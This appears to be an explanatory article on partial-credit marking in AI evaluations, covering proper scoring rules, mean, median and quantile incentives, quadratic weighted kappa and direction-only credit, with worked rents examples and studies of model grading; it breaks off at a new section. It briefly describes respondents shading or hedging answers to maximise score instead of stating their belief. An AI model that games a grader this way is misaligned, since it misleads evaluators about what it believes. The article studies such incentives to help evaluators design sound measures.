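# Partial credit in AI evaluations: what it rewards and how to score ordered and numerical answers

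## What partial credit is and how it shapes answers

Partial credit is any mark between none and full for an answer that is not exactly right. School examiners give it for sound working that ends in a wrong result. People who test and train AI systems often give it when answers lie on a scale, such as a severity grade, a quantity, or a forecast of whether something will rise or fall. The marking scheme sets how much credit a close answer gets, and this determines which answer scores highest on average. That answer may not be the one the respondent thinks most likely.

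Suppose a question asks what will happen to rents in a city next year and allows five answers: 1 (large fall), 2 (small fall), 3 (no change), 4 (small rise) and 5 (large rise). The respondent, who may be a person or a language model, has read that the city's main employer will either expand or leave. The respondent therefore gives probability 0.30 to a large fall, 0.05 to a small fall, 0.10 to no change, 0.15 to a small rise and 0.40 to a large rise. These probabilities are the respondent's belief. The grader sees only a point answer, meaning a single category (or, on other questions, a single number) with no probabilities attached.

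The expected score of a point answer is the average of the marks it would get under each possible truth, weighted by the probability of that truth. If a scheme gives full marks for an exact hit and takes off a quarter of the mark for each step of distance, answer 5 has an expected score of 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.575. The best-scoring answer for a given belief and scheme is the one with the highest expected score. The table gives the expected score of every answer under this scheme (absolute distance), under exact-match marking, and under a scheme that takes off one sixteenth of the mark times the square of the distance. The best-scoring answer in each column is in bold.

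| Answer | Exact match (equals the belief) | Absolute distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large fall | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.488 |
| 2 small fall | 0.050 | 0.525 | 0.713 |
| 3 no change | 0.100 | 0.600 | **0.813** |
| 4 small rise | 0.150 | **0.625** | 0.788 |
| 5 large rise | **0.400** | 0.575 | 0.638 |

The respondent's belief is the same in all three columns, but a different answer has the highest expected score in each. Under squared distance, that answer is "no change", which the respondent thinks is only 10% likely, even though it is 70% sure of a large move in one direction or the other. The incentive is fairly strong, since sticking with 5 lowers the expected score by 0.175 of a mark.

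### When a point answer is honest

Whether 5 is the honest answer and 3 a dodge depends on the question. If it asks for the most likely category (the mode), the honest answer is 5. If it asks for the median, the point at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, the honest answer is 4. If it asks for the mean, which is 3.3 for this belief, the nearest category is 3. Absolute distance rewards the median and squared distance rewards the mean, which explains the results in the table. The question "what will happen to rents?" doesn't specify which of these to report, so a respondent who answers 3 isn't lying.

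Forecasters often don't know how their forecasts will be scored. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked for a "best prediction" may report means, medians or modes because nobody has told them what "best" means. Gneiting uses a simulation to show how misleading the resulting comparisons can be. One forecaster of a volatile asset price knows the process that generates it and reports the true mean each day, while another reports 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant forecast has a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher average squared error (7.61 against 5.07). When the informed forecaster learns that absolute error is the measure, they use the same knowledge to report the median, which is the right summary for that score, and their average absolute error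 falls to 0.86.

Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or naming the summary wanted and using a score that matches it. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) likewise argues that a matching score rewards truthful answers once the request names the summary.

Shading is moving a point answer away from the summary the question asked for because another value scores better. For example, a respondent is shading if the question asks for the most likely category and they answer 3, which they think is less likely, because the grader uses squared distance. Hedging is answering to get credit under several outcomes instead of saying what one believes. It often happens in the wording. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, cuts the reward when a caption has too many phrases of the form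 "X or Y". It allows more of them in longer captions because some uncertainty is natural and the penalty is meant only for systematic hedging.

A respondent can admit uncertainty without hedging by giving the grader all five probabilities, which state the respondent's belief in full. Grading such an answer requires a scoring rule, a formula that scores a stated probability distribution against what happened. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer gives a worse one.

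Plausible formulas can fail this test. One such formula sets the score equal to the probability placed on the category that came true. The rents respondent then has an expected score of 0.285 for reporting honestly and 0.40 for claiming to be certain of a large rise. *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009) shows that in a classroom, under this formula, a student who is 85% sure of an answer and one who is 51% sure both claim certainty and get the same mark. The quadratic rule, which is strictly proper, sets the score at twice the probability placed on the truth minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. Under this rule, the respondent's expected score is still 0.285 for reporting honestly, but it is −0.20 for claiming to be certain of a large rise. The ranked probability score is also proper, and it takes account of distance along the scale.

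### Why graders give partial credit

Exact-match marking isn't a safe default either, because it ignores how far wrong an answer is. If rents rise sharply, it gives the same zero to "small rise" and "large fall", though few people who had to act on the forecast would see those as equal mistakes. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied a six-grade clinical scale and note that a one-step error on it is far less consequential than a four-step one. Much of the recent debate about how to mark language models leaves out the size of errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, sort replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", and say that their framework does not distinguish errors of different magnitudes.

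Partial credit can also give more information per question, which matters when questions are expensive to write. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skill, includes questions with several correct options. Giving half credit for an incomplete selection clearly raised every model's score. The researchers inferred that the models more often overlook correct options than pick wrong ones, a difference that all-or-nothing scoring could not have shown.

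Finer marks help only if the differences between them are meaningful, though. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, estimated ability once from right/wrong marks and once from the share of probability a model put on the answer options. The right/wrong marks predicted held-out responses better, probably because the models' option probabilities are noisy. This is evidence against basing graded marks on option probabilities, but not against giving partial credit for closeness to a known true answer.

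Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that a score should approximate how useful a response is, and that usefulness depends on context. Overestimating a lift's capacity on its sign is worse than making a small error while helping a student revise. On this view, deducting the same amount for overestimates and underestimates assumes that both are equally bad for the user, which may be false.

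The amount of partial credit to give is also a choice, and it can change a model's standing. Vietnam's school-leaving exam groups true/false statements in fours and gives 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points for one, two, three or four correct answers. Proportional credit would give 0.75 for three. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, scored eight models both ways. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly, averaging 0.926 points per question under proportional credit and 0.884 under the official scheme. On the 2025 History paper, switching from proportional to official scoring lowered it from the 90th percentile of human candidates to the 77th.

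More generous scoring gives more credit for guessing. A candidate who flips a coin for each of a question's four statements can expect about 0.06 of a point per question if all four must be right to earn credit, 0.31 under the Vietnamese scheme, and 0.50 under proportional credit.

### How a score reaches a model's behaviour

The table of expected scores assumes a respondent who works out the best-scoring answer and gives it. Language models may not do this, but a scoring scheme can still push their responses toward that answer through training, the prompt, or the choice of which models to keep.

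Partial credit shapes answers most directly through training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces sample responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely, even if the model is never told how scoring works. If "no change" earns more reward than "large rise" over thousands of questions like the one about rents, the updates favour "no change". Trainers still have a good reason to use partial credit. *BOW* (2025), which presents a method for training models to reason about plausible next words, argues informally that soft partial-credit rewards give a denser learning signal than hit-or-miss ones.

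A grader can also state the scoring scheme in the prompt and leave the model to adapt. The evidence so far is about whether models answer at all, which is a simpler decision than where to answer on a scale. Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated reward rose, but not enough. At the two highest rewards, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

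Smaller models seem even less responsive to the stated reward. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated reward for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.9 of a mark lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise by then, but that does not fully explain the result, because without the line the higher reward lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

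Even a model that did act on the number would need a fair idea of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides the incentive but not that knowledge. A model told "we mark by squared distance" may not change its answer from 5 to 3.

A scoring scheme can shape answers through selection even if no model ever encounters it. Developers try out data, architectures and training methods and keep what scores well, so Kalai and colleagues treat scores as something the whole development process optimises. In their experiment, each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the result from 0.43 to 0.52 under a score that deducts a mark for each wrong answer. A team selecting on accuracy would therefore reject a method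 that it would keep if it deducted for errors.

Partial credit can also change which model someone chooses. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, Gemini has a higher average reward with partial credit than Opus, 0.513 to 0.438, but Opus passes tasks in full more often, in 84 of 200 attempts to Gemini's 77. The uncertainty intervals for average reward overlap widely, so neither lead is secure.

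### Habits that a score hides

A partial-credit scheme can hide an odd pattern in a model's answers without having caused it. Zhang and colleagues asked several models to grade clock drawings, which are used as a quick screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 came within one grade of the human score on 92% of 597 drawings, about the same as the best purpose-trained image model (91%). But it underused both ends of the scale, tending to grade 0s as 1s and 5s as 4s. The within-one measure counts these errors as correct, so even a rater that never used 0 or 5 could score 100%.

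Zhang and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the drawings, so the within-one score did not teach it to play safe in this study. Neither giving it thirty graded examples covering the full scale nor taking the clinical terms out of the instructions removed the habit. We cannot tell from their experiment whether some earlier stage of GPT-5's training rewarded playing safe.

Average distance can also hide large errors for some people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models answer a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote a set of Facebook posts would, then compared the resulting trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with that person's own. GPT-4's Openness scores were off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for values drawn at random from a population distribution. But its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people lowest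 in Openness and about 0.2 for the highest quarter. Half the people scored 4.25 or more, so a model that habitually guesses high can be close for most of them without having any insight into them. Gemma and Llama, two open models, had an average error of 0.47 without seeing any posts.

The label a model chooses most often need not be in the middle of the scale. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) covers nine models on 36 datasets with ordered labels. On nearly all of the datasets, the models spread their answers over too few labels. The most frequent label from one of these models, JEV 1.13, was in the lowest third of the scale on 21 datasets and in the middle third on 9.

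## Credit that falls with distance from the truth

If a scheme takes marks off for distance, the best-scoring answer is the one with the smallest expected penalty, which is the average penalty weighted by the probabilities in the belief. For the question about rents, "no change" is 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 steps from the five possible truths, so its expected distance is 0.30 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.6 steps. If the penalty is the squared distance, its expected penalty is 0.30 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.40 × 4 = 3.0.

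| Answer | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 large fall | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| 2 small fall | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 no change | 1.6 | **3.0** |
| 4 small rise | **1.5** | 3.4 |
| 5 large rise | 1.7 | 5.8 |

### Median, quantile and mean

A quicker way to find the best answer under absolute distance is to start at answer 1 and move up one step at a time. Moving up from an answer adds one step of distance if the truth is at or below that answer, and removes one if the truth is above it. The move therefore reduces the expected distance as long as the probability that the truth is at or below the current answer is less than one half. For rents, the cumulative probabilities are 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 1.00, so each move up to answer 4 helps but moving from 4 to 5 does not, which makes the best answer 4, the median.

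The same argument covers unequal penalties. Suppose each step of overestimation loses *a* points and each step of underestimation loses *b*. Raising the answer improves the expected score until the cumulative probability reaches *b*/(*a* + *b*), so the best answer is the quantile at that level. If underestimates of rents lose three times as many points as overestimates, the level is 0.75 and the best answer is "large rise". If the ratio is reversed, the level is 0.25 and the best answer is "large fall". Overestimating the capacity of a lift is dangerous, so a grader might penalise overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates. The best answer is then the 10% quantile, a figure that the respondent thinks the true capacity has a 90% chance of exceeding.

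For squared distance, the best answer is the mean of the belief, or the category nearest the mean if only whole categories are allowed. To see why, split each error into the gap between the truth and the mean and the gap between the mean and the answer. When we square the sum and average it, the cross term is zero because the truth is on average neither above nor below the mean. This leaves the variance of the belief plus the squared gap between the answer and the mean, which for rents is 2.91 + (answer − 3.3)². The answer affects only the second term, which shrinks as the answer gets closer to the mean.

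Gneiting calls a score consistent for a summary of a probability distribution if reporting that summary always gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and absolute error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently for a quantile. He also reports Savage's result that, among scores that depend only on the distance between the answer and the truth, squared error is essentially the only one consistent for the mean. A grader who deducts the cube of that distance is therefore no longer rewarding the mean.

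A floor on the credit can also change which answer is best to give. On the rents scale, the deduction reaches the full mark only at the far end, so the floor has no effect. But if an answer to a numerical question loses 1% of the mark per unit of error, down to a minimum of zero, every answer 100 or more units out earns nothing. A respondent who thinks the truth is near either 0 or 1,000 then does best by picking the more likely of the two, much as under a tolerance band.

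### Skewed beliefs and percentage error

If a belief is symmetric, its mean and median are the same, so it doesn't matter which one the scheme rewards. But beliefs about quantities are often skewed, because a quantity that can't fall below zero can still be many times larger than expected.

Suppose a respondent has to estimate how many people attended a meeting. Their belief about the number is lognormal (its logarithm follows a normal curve), with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 1, so they think there is a 68% chance that the number lies between 37 and 272. The table gives the best-scoring answer under each of five penalties.

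| Penalty | Best-scoring answer | Chance that the truth is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error as a share of the truth | 37 | 84% |
| Absolute error | 100 | 50% |
| Squared error | 165 | 31% |
| Absolute error, underestimates costing three times as much | 196 | 25% |
| Absolute error as a share of the answer | 272 | 16% |

The first row is ordinary percentage error. To score best under it, a respondent should give a number they are 84% sure is too low.

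This happens because an underestimate can never be more than 100% off, while an overestimate can be off by any percentage. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be 50 or 200. An answer of 200 is 300% too high if the truth is 50, but an answer of 50 is 75% too low if the truth is 200. The average percentage error is 150% for an answer of 200, 75% for 100 and 37.5% for 50.

By Gneiting's general rule, dividing the error by the true value is equivalent to weighting each possible true value by one over that value. The best answer is then the median of the reweighted belief, which gives small values more weight. In the two-value example, the reweighted probabilities are 80% for 50 and 20% for 200. In the meeting example, reweighting moves the median from 100 to 100/*e*, or about 37.

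The incentive can be strong enough to reward useless answers. With the lognormal belief, the expected percentage error is 68% for an answer of 37, 113% for the median and 197% for the mean. An answer of zero always has an error of 100%, so answering zero every time has a better expected score than reporting the median. In Gneiting's simulated asset market, the informed forecaster's average percentage error was about 18 times that of the rival who answered 0.05 every day.

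Despite these problems, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error in three surveys of organisations that Gneiting lists, published between 1995 and 2007. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, warns that using it to choose between forecasting methods systematically favours those that predict too low. He instead investigates the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to truth, under which predicting double the truth is as bad as predicting half of it. If the penalty is the absolute value of that logarithm, the best answer is again the median, 100 in the example. Both the prediction and the truth must be positive, so this method doesn't suit questions whose answer may be zero.

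Absolute error can also reward an unhelpful forecast. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, describes products that don't sell on most days. Their median daily demand is zero, so a forecaster judged on absolute error does best by predicting zero every day, which doesn't help a shop decide how much to stock.

### When bunching in the middle is correct

Under squared error, good estimates normally vary less than the true answers, although graders often see this as a fault. The best estimate for each case is the mean of the model's probability distribution for that case, and the less the model can tell cases apart, the closer those means lie to the overall average. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, a 2026 review, states that the least-squares predictor has the variance of the conditional mean, which is smaller than the variance of the outcome unless prediction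 is perfect.

Suppose the human grades for a set of essays average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with them. Squared error is lowest when the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the model stretches its estimates to match the standard deviation of the human grades, its average squared error rises from 0.64 to 0.80.

This makes one common chart misleading. The chart plots the model's average estimate at each true grade, and the estimates are too high for the worst essays and too low for the best. In the example, assuming a straight-line relationship, essays that humans graded 5 get an average estimate of 3.72 from a model that does exactly what squared error rewards. A better check is whether the essays that the model put at about 3.7 have human grades that average about 3.7. If they do, the model is reporting means correctly,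 and the bunching reflects its uncertainty about the grades.

Pulling estimates towards the centre is a fault if the task is to give, for example, the most likely grade or a set of grades with a realistic spread. How much it matters also depends on how people use the grades. Zhang and colleagues worry that bunching harms screening based on patients' clock drawings. But they count a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, so grading a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 doesn't change the screening result. Those errors would matter more to a doctor tracking how a patient's drawings change.

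Bunched answers are also weak evidence that a language model is reporting means. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik et al., 2024) points out that a model's most likely answer can be the wrong choice under absolute or squared error. It proposes sampling several answers and using them to compute the median for absolute error or the mean for squared error. *TRACT* (2025), a later paper on models that grade text, notes that this may still leave large errors if the model was trained for exact matches. These points also apply to squared-error rewards in training.

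### Quadratic weighted kappa

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of automated essay marking. The most common measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which combines squared distance with a correction for chance agreement. Reported values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

QWK compares the average squared distance between the model's grades and the human grades with what that average would be if the model's grades were shuffled at random among the essays. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first figure to the second. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

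Because the first figure is a squared error, QWK also gives graders some incentive to choose middle grades when they are unsure. A grader who can't decide whether an essay deserves a 2 or a 6 adds 16 to the squared distance by guessing wrong, but only 4 by answering 4. The chance correction counteracts this incentive, because bunched grades would have a small squared distance even if they were assigned at random. A grader who gives every essay the same grade therefore gets a QWK of 0, however sensible that grade is.

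*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) shows that, for a linear model that can give fractional grades, the estimates with the highest QWK are the least-squares estimates stretched away from the average until their spread equals that of the human grades. The stretching factor is one over the QWK of the stretched estimates. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, stretching raises the QWK from 0.53 to 0.60. An essay with an expected grade of 4 should get 4 under squared error and about 4.7 under QWK. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore gets a lower QWK than it would if its estimates were stretched.

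*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) used QWK to evaluate 22 language models that graded essays by American school students from 1 to 6. The models had the official marking guide but no graded examples. On 1,000 essays, the 18 open-weight models had QWKs between 0.27 and 0.60, with a median of 0.48. The usual threshold for operational use is 0.70, and the QWK between two human graders is about 0.745. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the four proprietary models, reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with an uncertainty interval from 0.59 to 0.85.

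All the models with downloadable weights clustered their grades more tightly than the human graders did. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 97% of the time, compared with 85% for the humans. Essays that humans graded 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and those graded 1 got an average of 2.15. Kimi-K2.6's average grade was only 0.01 below the humans', which made it look almost unbiased, but its grades were clustered as tightly as the other models'.

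The median model's grades were bunched into 0.62 times the spread of the human grades and had a rank correlation of 0.53 with them. Putting those figures into Vaughn and Justice's formula gives a QWK of about 0.47, close to the median that Rangel and Davalos report. Stretching the grades to the full human spread would raise it to only about 0.53. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians from different models, but it suggests that most of the shortfall comes from misjudging which essays are better rather than from bunching.

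The paper attributes the problem to calibration (how the models' grades map onto the human scale) rather than to the models' capacity. Its results only partly support that explanation. After the researchers used 100 human-graded essays to reset the boundaries between grades, the best model's QWK on the remaining essays was 0.538, lower than its original 0.604. Averaging the three best models before resetting the boundaries gave 0.621. The large gain, to 0.758, came from adding essay length, which reached 0.688 on its own. Length adds new information, so calibration doesn't explain the whole gain, and students who knew that length counted could pad their essays to get higher grades.

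Training on human grades doesn't remove the bunching either. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had been trained on 480 graded essays. The test used 12,100 other essays by learners of English, graded on a three-band scale, and the model's QWK was 0.702. It put 60% of the essays in the medium band, compared with 54% for the official graders, and graded 42% of the low essays as medium. Its grades were within one band of the official ones 99.98% of the time, but this means little because, with three bands, a grade can only be further off if the model rates a low essay high or a high essay low.

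The chance correction also makes QWK depend on which essays are in the set. In Gayed's data, the model's band matched the official one exactly on 76.5% of essays by German speakers and 75.6% of those by Italian speakers, but QWK was 0.53 for the German group and 0.68 for the Italian. Only 15 of the 1,100 German speakers' essays were in the low band, so less disagreement was expected by chance, and each error lowered QWK more. Comparing QWK across groups, or across benchmarks with different mixes of grades, can therefore be misleading.

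### Are the steps equal?

Marking by distance on an ordered scale requires deciding how far apart the categories are. Numbering them 1 to 5 and subtracting makes every step equal, which may not match what the labels mean. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of essay marking, similarly criticises quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) because its fixed quadratic penalty may not reflect what the marking guide means by each grade.

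The assumption can change the best-scoring answer. Suppose that "large" in the rents question means about 10% and "small" about 2%. The categories are then at −10, −2, 0, 2 and 10, and the mean of the respondent's belief is a rise of 1.2%. Under squared distance, the best answer changes from "no change" to "small rise", although the respondent's probabilities haven't changed. Absolute distance is safer because the best answer is still the median. Changing the gap between two categories affects how much moving the answer across it raises or lowers the expected score, but not whether the move helps.

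Unequal steps can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a grader gives every reply from one model a 3, and gives another model's replies a 2 half the time and a 5 the other half. Their averages are 3.0 and 3.5. If the step from 2 to 3 separates unusable replies from usable ones and counts as three ordinary steps, the five grades are worth 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The averages are then 5.0 and 4.5, so the first model scores higher.

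Researchers commonly assume equal steps, often without noticing. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Of 527 statistical tests on ordered data, 319 assumed equal steps. Of those, 154 used methods that don't assume a normal distribution and so may look safe. Citing work by Liddell and Kruschke, they say the assumption can produce false positives, hide real effects and reverse the order of group averages. Most researchers accept the objection for single ratings but disagree about totals over several related ratings, which some consider robust enough to treat as ordinary numbers.

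Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make the same criticism of leaderboards that average scores from a language model judge. They propose a statistical model that estimates the gaps between grades from the data. Their test on real leaderboard data corrected for the judge's preferences over position, length and model family, so it doesn't measure how much unequal gaps between grades distort a leaderboard.

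In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge scored eight models on several numerical ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 0.74 to 1.48. After conversion to a common scale, the average scores moved by up to a few points, but the models' ranking stayed the same on both benchmarks. This offers some reassurance that the choice of range doesn't affect rankings. But the numbers in each range are evenly spaced, so the result is little evidence about whether a judge's 4 is as far from its 5 as from its 3.

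### Naming the summary in the question

A designer can write Gneiting's remedy, a named summary with a matching score, straight into the question:

- For the median: "Give the number that you think the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of." Score it by absolute error.
- For the mean: "Give the average you would expect over many cases like this one." Score it by squared error.
- For a quantile: "Give a number that you think has a 90% chance of being enough." Score it by absolute error, with underestimates costing nine times as much as overestimates.

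Exact-match marking is the consistent choice when a question asks for the most likely category. Benchmarks that report several error measures need more than one answer per question. Gneiting says competitors should be free to submit a different forecast for each measure when the measures reward different summaries.

For some summaries, no formula that compares the answer with what happened will always reward honest reporting, even when the question clearly asks for that summary. Gneiting proves this for the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%, which is a popular measure of financial risk.

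Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) poses a different problem, because the best grade for one essay depends on the spread of grades across the whole set. Telling a model to match the human graders' spread comes closest to telling it how to score well, but a model that grades one essay at a time can follow that instruction only if someone tells it the spread.

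## Credit for getting the direction right

Direction-only credit rewards a respondent for predicting the right direction of a change, whatever its size. In its simplest form, a respondent who predicts a rise gets the mark if there is any rise. On an ordered scale, a grader may instead give full marks for the exact category and half marks for a wrong category on the right side of "no change".

Suppose the main employer in another city may leave, which would cause a large fall in rents, or expand, which would raise them by an amount that is hard to judge. The respondent gives probability 0.36 to a large fall, 0.02 to a small fall, 0.02 to no change, 0.30 to a small rise and 0.30 to a large rise. The table shows the expected score of each answer.

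| Answer | Exact match | Sign only | Exact match, with half credit for sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large fall | **0.36** | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 2 small fall | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 no change | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 small rise | 0.30 | **0.60** | **0.45** |
| 5 large rise | 0.30 | **0.60** | **0.45** |

Under exact-match marking, "large fall" has the highest expected score because it is the most likely single category. With half credit for the right direction, either rise has an expected score of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for "large fall", because a respondent who picks the wrong size of rise still gets half a mark.

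### When half credit changes the best answer

Let *p* be the probability of the chosen category, *P* the total probability of all the categories on its side of zero, and *c* the credit for getting only the sign right. The expected score is (1 − *c*)*p* + *cP*. At half credit, this is the average of *p* and *P*.

Every category on one side has the same *P*, so the best answer on each side is always that side's most likely category, and the credit affects only the choice between sides. In the example, "large fall" leads by 0.06 as a single category, but the rises lead by 0.22 in total probability. A rise becomes the best answer once 0.22*c* is greater than 0.06(1 − *c*), or *c* is above about 0.21. At half credit, the respondent should switch sides whenever the other side leads in total probability by more than the most likely category leads as a single category.

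A squared-distance penalty makes "no change" the best answer for a respondent with this belief, even though they think it is only 2% likely, but half credit for the correct sign adds nothing to that answer's score.

A user would want the switch to a rise if their decision depends only on the sign, as it would for a council that has to open a hardship fund of a fixed size if rents rise at all. For a tenant deciding whether to fix the rent now, the amount matters too. If "large" means 10% and "small" means 2%, the mean of the respondent's belief is a fall of 0.04%, so the tenant has almost nothing to gain on average from fixing the rent, even though a rise is more likely than not.

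Some graders address this by giving larger moves more weight. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests whether language models can predict how markets will react to economic announcements. It argues that direction matters most to a trader because it determines whether to bet on a rise or a fall. Its score weights each event by economic magnitude. If the weight is the size of the move that follows, the best answer is the sign of the mean move, even if the other direction is more likely. For the rents belief, the weighted scores are 3.64 for a fall and 3.60 for a rise. On the benchmark's own score, GPT-5 led with 0.572, but a simple statistical baseline did about as well.

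### What the sign leaves out

Under sign-only credit, a respondent who expects a rise gets the same mark for predicting 2% or 200%. The scheme therefore gives no incentive to predict a sensible size, and the score doesn't measure how accurate the predicted sizes are.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can be much better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. The researchers edited saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game, for example by changing a civilisation's treasury, and had models predict how each edit would change later quantities. They ran the game with and without each edit to measure the actual effect. In the main setting, ten of eleven models predicted the direction better than chance, but all eleven did worse on size than they would have by always predicting no effect. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of predictions with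 the right sign were more than twice the true size.

That last figure is weak evidence of exaggeration, because even a sensible prediction will be more than double an effect that turns out to be tiny. A better test used placebo edits, which should have had little or no effect. The models changed their forecasts about as much for these as for real edits, so they were overreacting. A leaderboard that reported only direction would have hidden this, although direction-only credit didn't cause it, since the benchmark also scores size.

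"No change" also needs its own rule. Under the half-credit scheme, it can earn full credit but never half, so a respondent may score better by avoiding it even when it is the most likely answer. Suppose a respondent assigns probabilities of 0.06 to a large fall, 0.12 to a small fall, 0.34 to no change, 0.28 to a small rise and 0.20 to a large rise. Answering "no change" has an expected score of 0.34, but answering "small rise" has an expected score of 0.28 + 0.20/2 = 0.38, because it earns half credit if the rise is large.

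Models may not use a "no change" label well even when they have one. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 19 language models to predict the findings of published economics and finance studies. The possible labels were positive, negative, mixed and no statistically significant effect. Averaged over the tasks, the models were right on 78% of the positive effects, 64% of the negative ones and only 19% of the non-significant ones. Some of this may be sensible guessing, because most effects in the data are positive or negative, and under exact-match marking the best guess is the most likely label. The non-significant label also doesn't mean that the effect is zero, since a small study can miss a real effect.

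When the true change is close to zero, noise can give the measured change the wrong sign. Suppose repeated measurements of the same change vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the true change is 0.25, the measured sign is right 60% of the time, so even a forecaster who knew the true change would score 60%. That forecaster's score rises to 84% for a true change of 1 and 98% for a true change of 2. A good forecaster can therefore get a mediocre score on a test with many tiny changes.

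### When one direction is more common

A forecaster can score well on direction by always giving the more common answer. For example, share prices usually rise over long periods, so a forecaster can do well by always answering "up". In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) re-examined a result from earlier in the same project. A version of the forecasting model TimesFM, adapted to share prices, had seemed to predict direction with about 80% accuracy, but on only about 45 test windows. When Cheung recreated the conditions with many more shares, the model was right 62.6% of the time over 128 trading days, while always answering "up" was right 70.4% of the time.

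The rise in accuracy over longer periods can be especially misleading. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) reports 57.0% directional accuracy at 30 days and 97.6% at one year, but its model doesn't beat always predicting a positive return at any horizon it tested. Always predicting a rise is much less accurate over a single day. In *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026), it was right on 52.6% of 800 trading days for a fund that tracks the American stock market.

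Adding categories for the size of the movement doesn't remove the problem. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had models predict how medium-sized companies' shares would move over three and six months, using five categories from "strong down" to "strong up". Their reported baseline is random guessing, which scores 20%. But 43.7% of the outcomes were "strong up", so always giving that answer would have scored 43.7%. Without news to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.9% at three months and 13.2% at six, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.9% and 7.9%. Both models rarely chose the two extreme categories, which together made up 73% of the outcomes. The constant answer has an unfair advantage, because nobody knew beforehand that "strong up" would be so common.

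A model can also end up giving the same answer every time. On the economics questions in EconCausal, Llama 3.2 1B was right 57% of the time, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.1 8B at 52%. But its average F1 score across the four labels, which counts rare labels as much as common ones, was only 0.18, compared with 0.29 for the larger model. A model that always answered "positive" would score almost exactly 0.18 if 57% of the effects were positive.

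### Predicting machine-learning experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) scored the same predictions for both direction and size. They wanted to know whether a model can tell which research ideas are worth testing, because testing them is slow and expensive.

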